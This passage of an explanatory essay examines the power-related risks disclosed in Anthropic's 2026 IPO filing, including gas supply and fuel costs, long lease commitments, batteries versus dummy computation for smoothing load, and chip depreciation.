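Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised about $81 billion, the largest stock offering in history, as Worland (2026) reports in *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic’s IPO*. Companies that sell shares in the United States must warn investors about important risks and can be sued if they leave one out. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, is therefore a useful guide to which problems a large AI company worries about, though not to how likely each one is.

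In the filing's section on "Electrical Power and Fuel Constraints", the company says that some planned data centers will run on their own gas plants. Its main concern there is getting enough pipeline capacity, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *AI Giant Anthropic Tells Wall Street It Needs Gas—and Pipelines* (2026). The company also warns of volatile gas prices and waits of several years for turbines, generators and transformers, Hong reports. Press coverage of the filing focuses on these supply problems, not on equipment wearing out early.

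EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026) reports, from an amended version of the filing, that Anthropic will pay for the fuel at some of these sites. There, it would also pay for the gas burned to power dummy computation. A tenant that pays for fuel has a reason to prefer batteries, while a landlord who buys the batteries but not the fuel has a reason to prefer dummy computation. Latitude Media quotes the filing's warning that clean energy, including battery storage, "may not be available in the quantities or on the timelines we require".

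Anthropic has promised to pay for far more capacity than it has built. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, but by June 30 it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Other companies borrow against those promises, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Some of the power agreements run for 20 years, while *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) emphasizes that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time. If a leased campus suffers frequent outages, Anthropic could lose customers while still owing most of the rent.

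The company's one good defense against late power is to reserve buildings early but wait to commit to chips until it knows better how many it needs, an approach called "Anthropic Direct" in the filing. Buildings take longer to arrange and cost less than the chips inside them. If a power plant opens a year late, a company that has not yet ordered its GPUs avoids most of the $3.3 billion loss in the example, but the approach doesn't help once the campus is running.

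### Costs that power swings don't cause

A cost is due to power swings only if the same campus would have avoided it with a steady load. Most of the expenses in the news about AI data centers would have arisen even with a steady load. For example, Latitude Media links higher gas prices to the war with Iran and strong demand for US exports. The Information describes a Chinese transformer that workers had to rebuild and a fiber installation that flooded an aquifer. Bryant mentions electricians who earn $750,000 a year.

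A rise in fuel prices can easily cost more than smoothing the power swings. If the example campus's gas plant burns 8 million British thermal units (BTU) of fuel per megawatt-hour, an increase of $1 per million BTU adds $53 million a year to its fuel bill, about twice the yearly cost of the battery. If a gas-powered campus misses its profit target, an investor should therefore check the fuel bill before attributing the shortfall to the turbines.

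Chip depreciation is a separate cost, but it also makes each outage more expensive. Malik reports that investors already worry that data centers may lose value faster than their owners estimate. If the GPUs on the example campus last three years instead of five, every idle minute wastes about $10,500 of their value instead of $6,300. The same battery would then have to prevent only about 60% as much downtime to justify its price.
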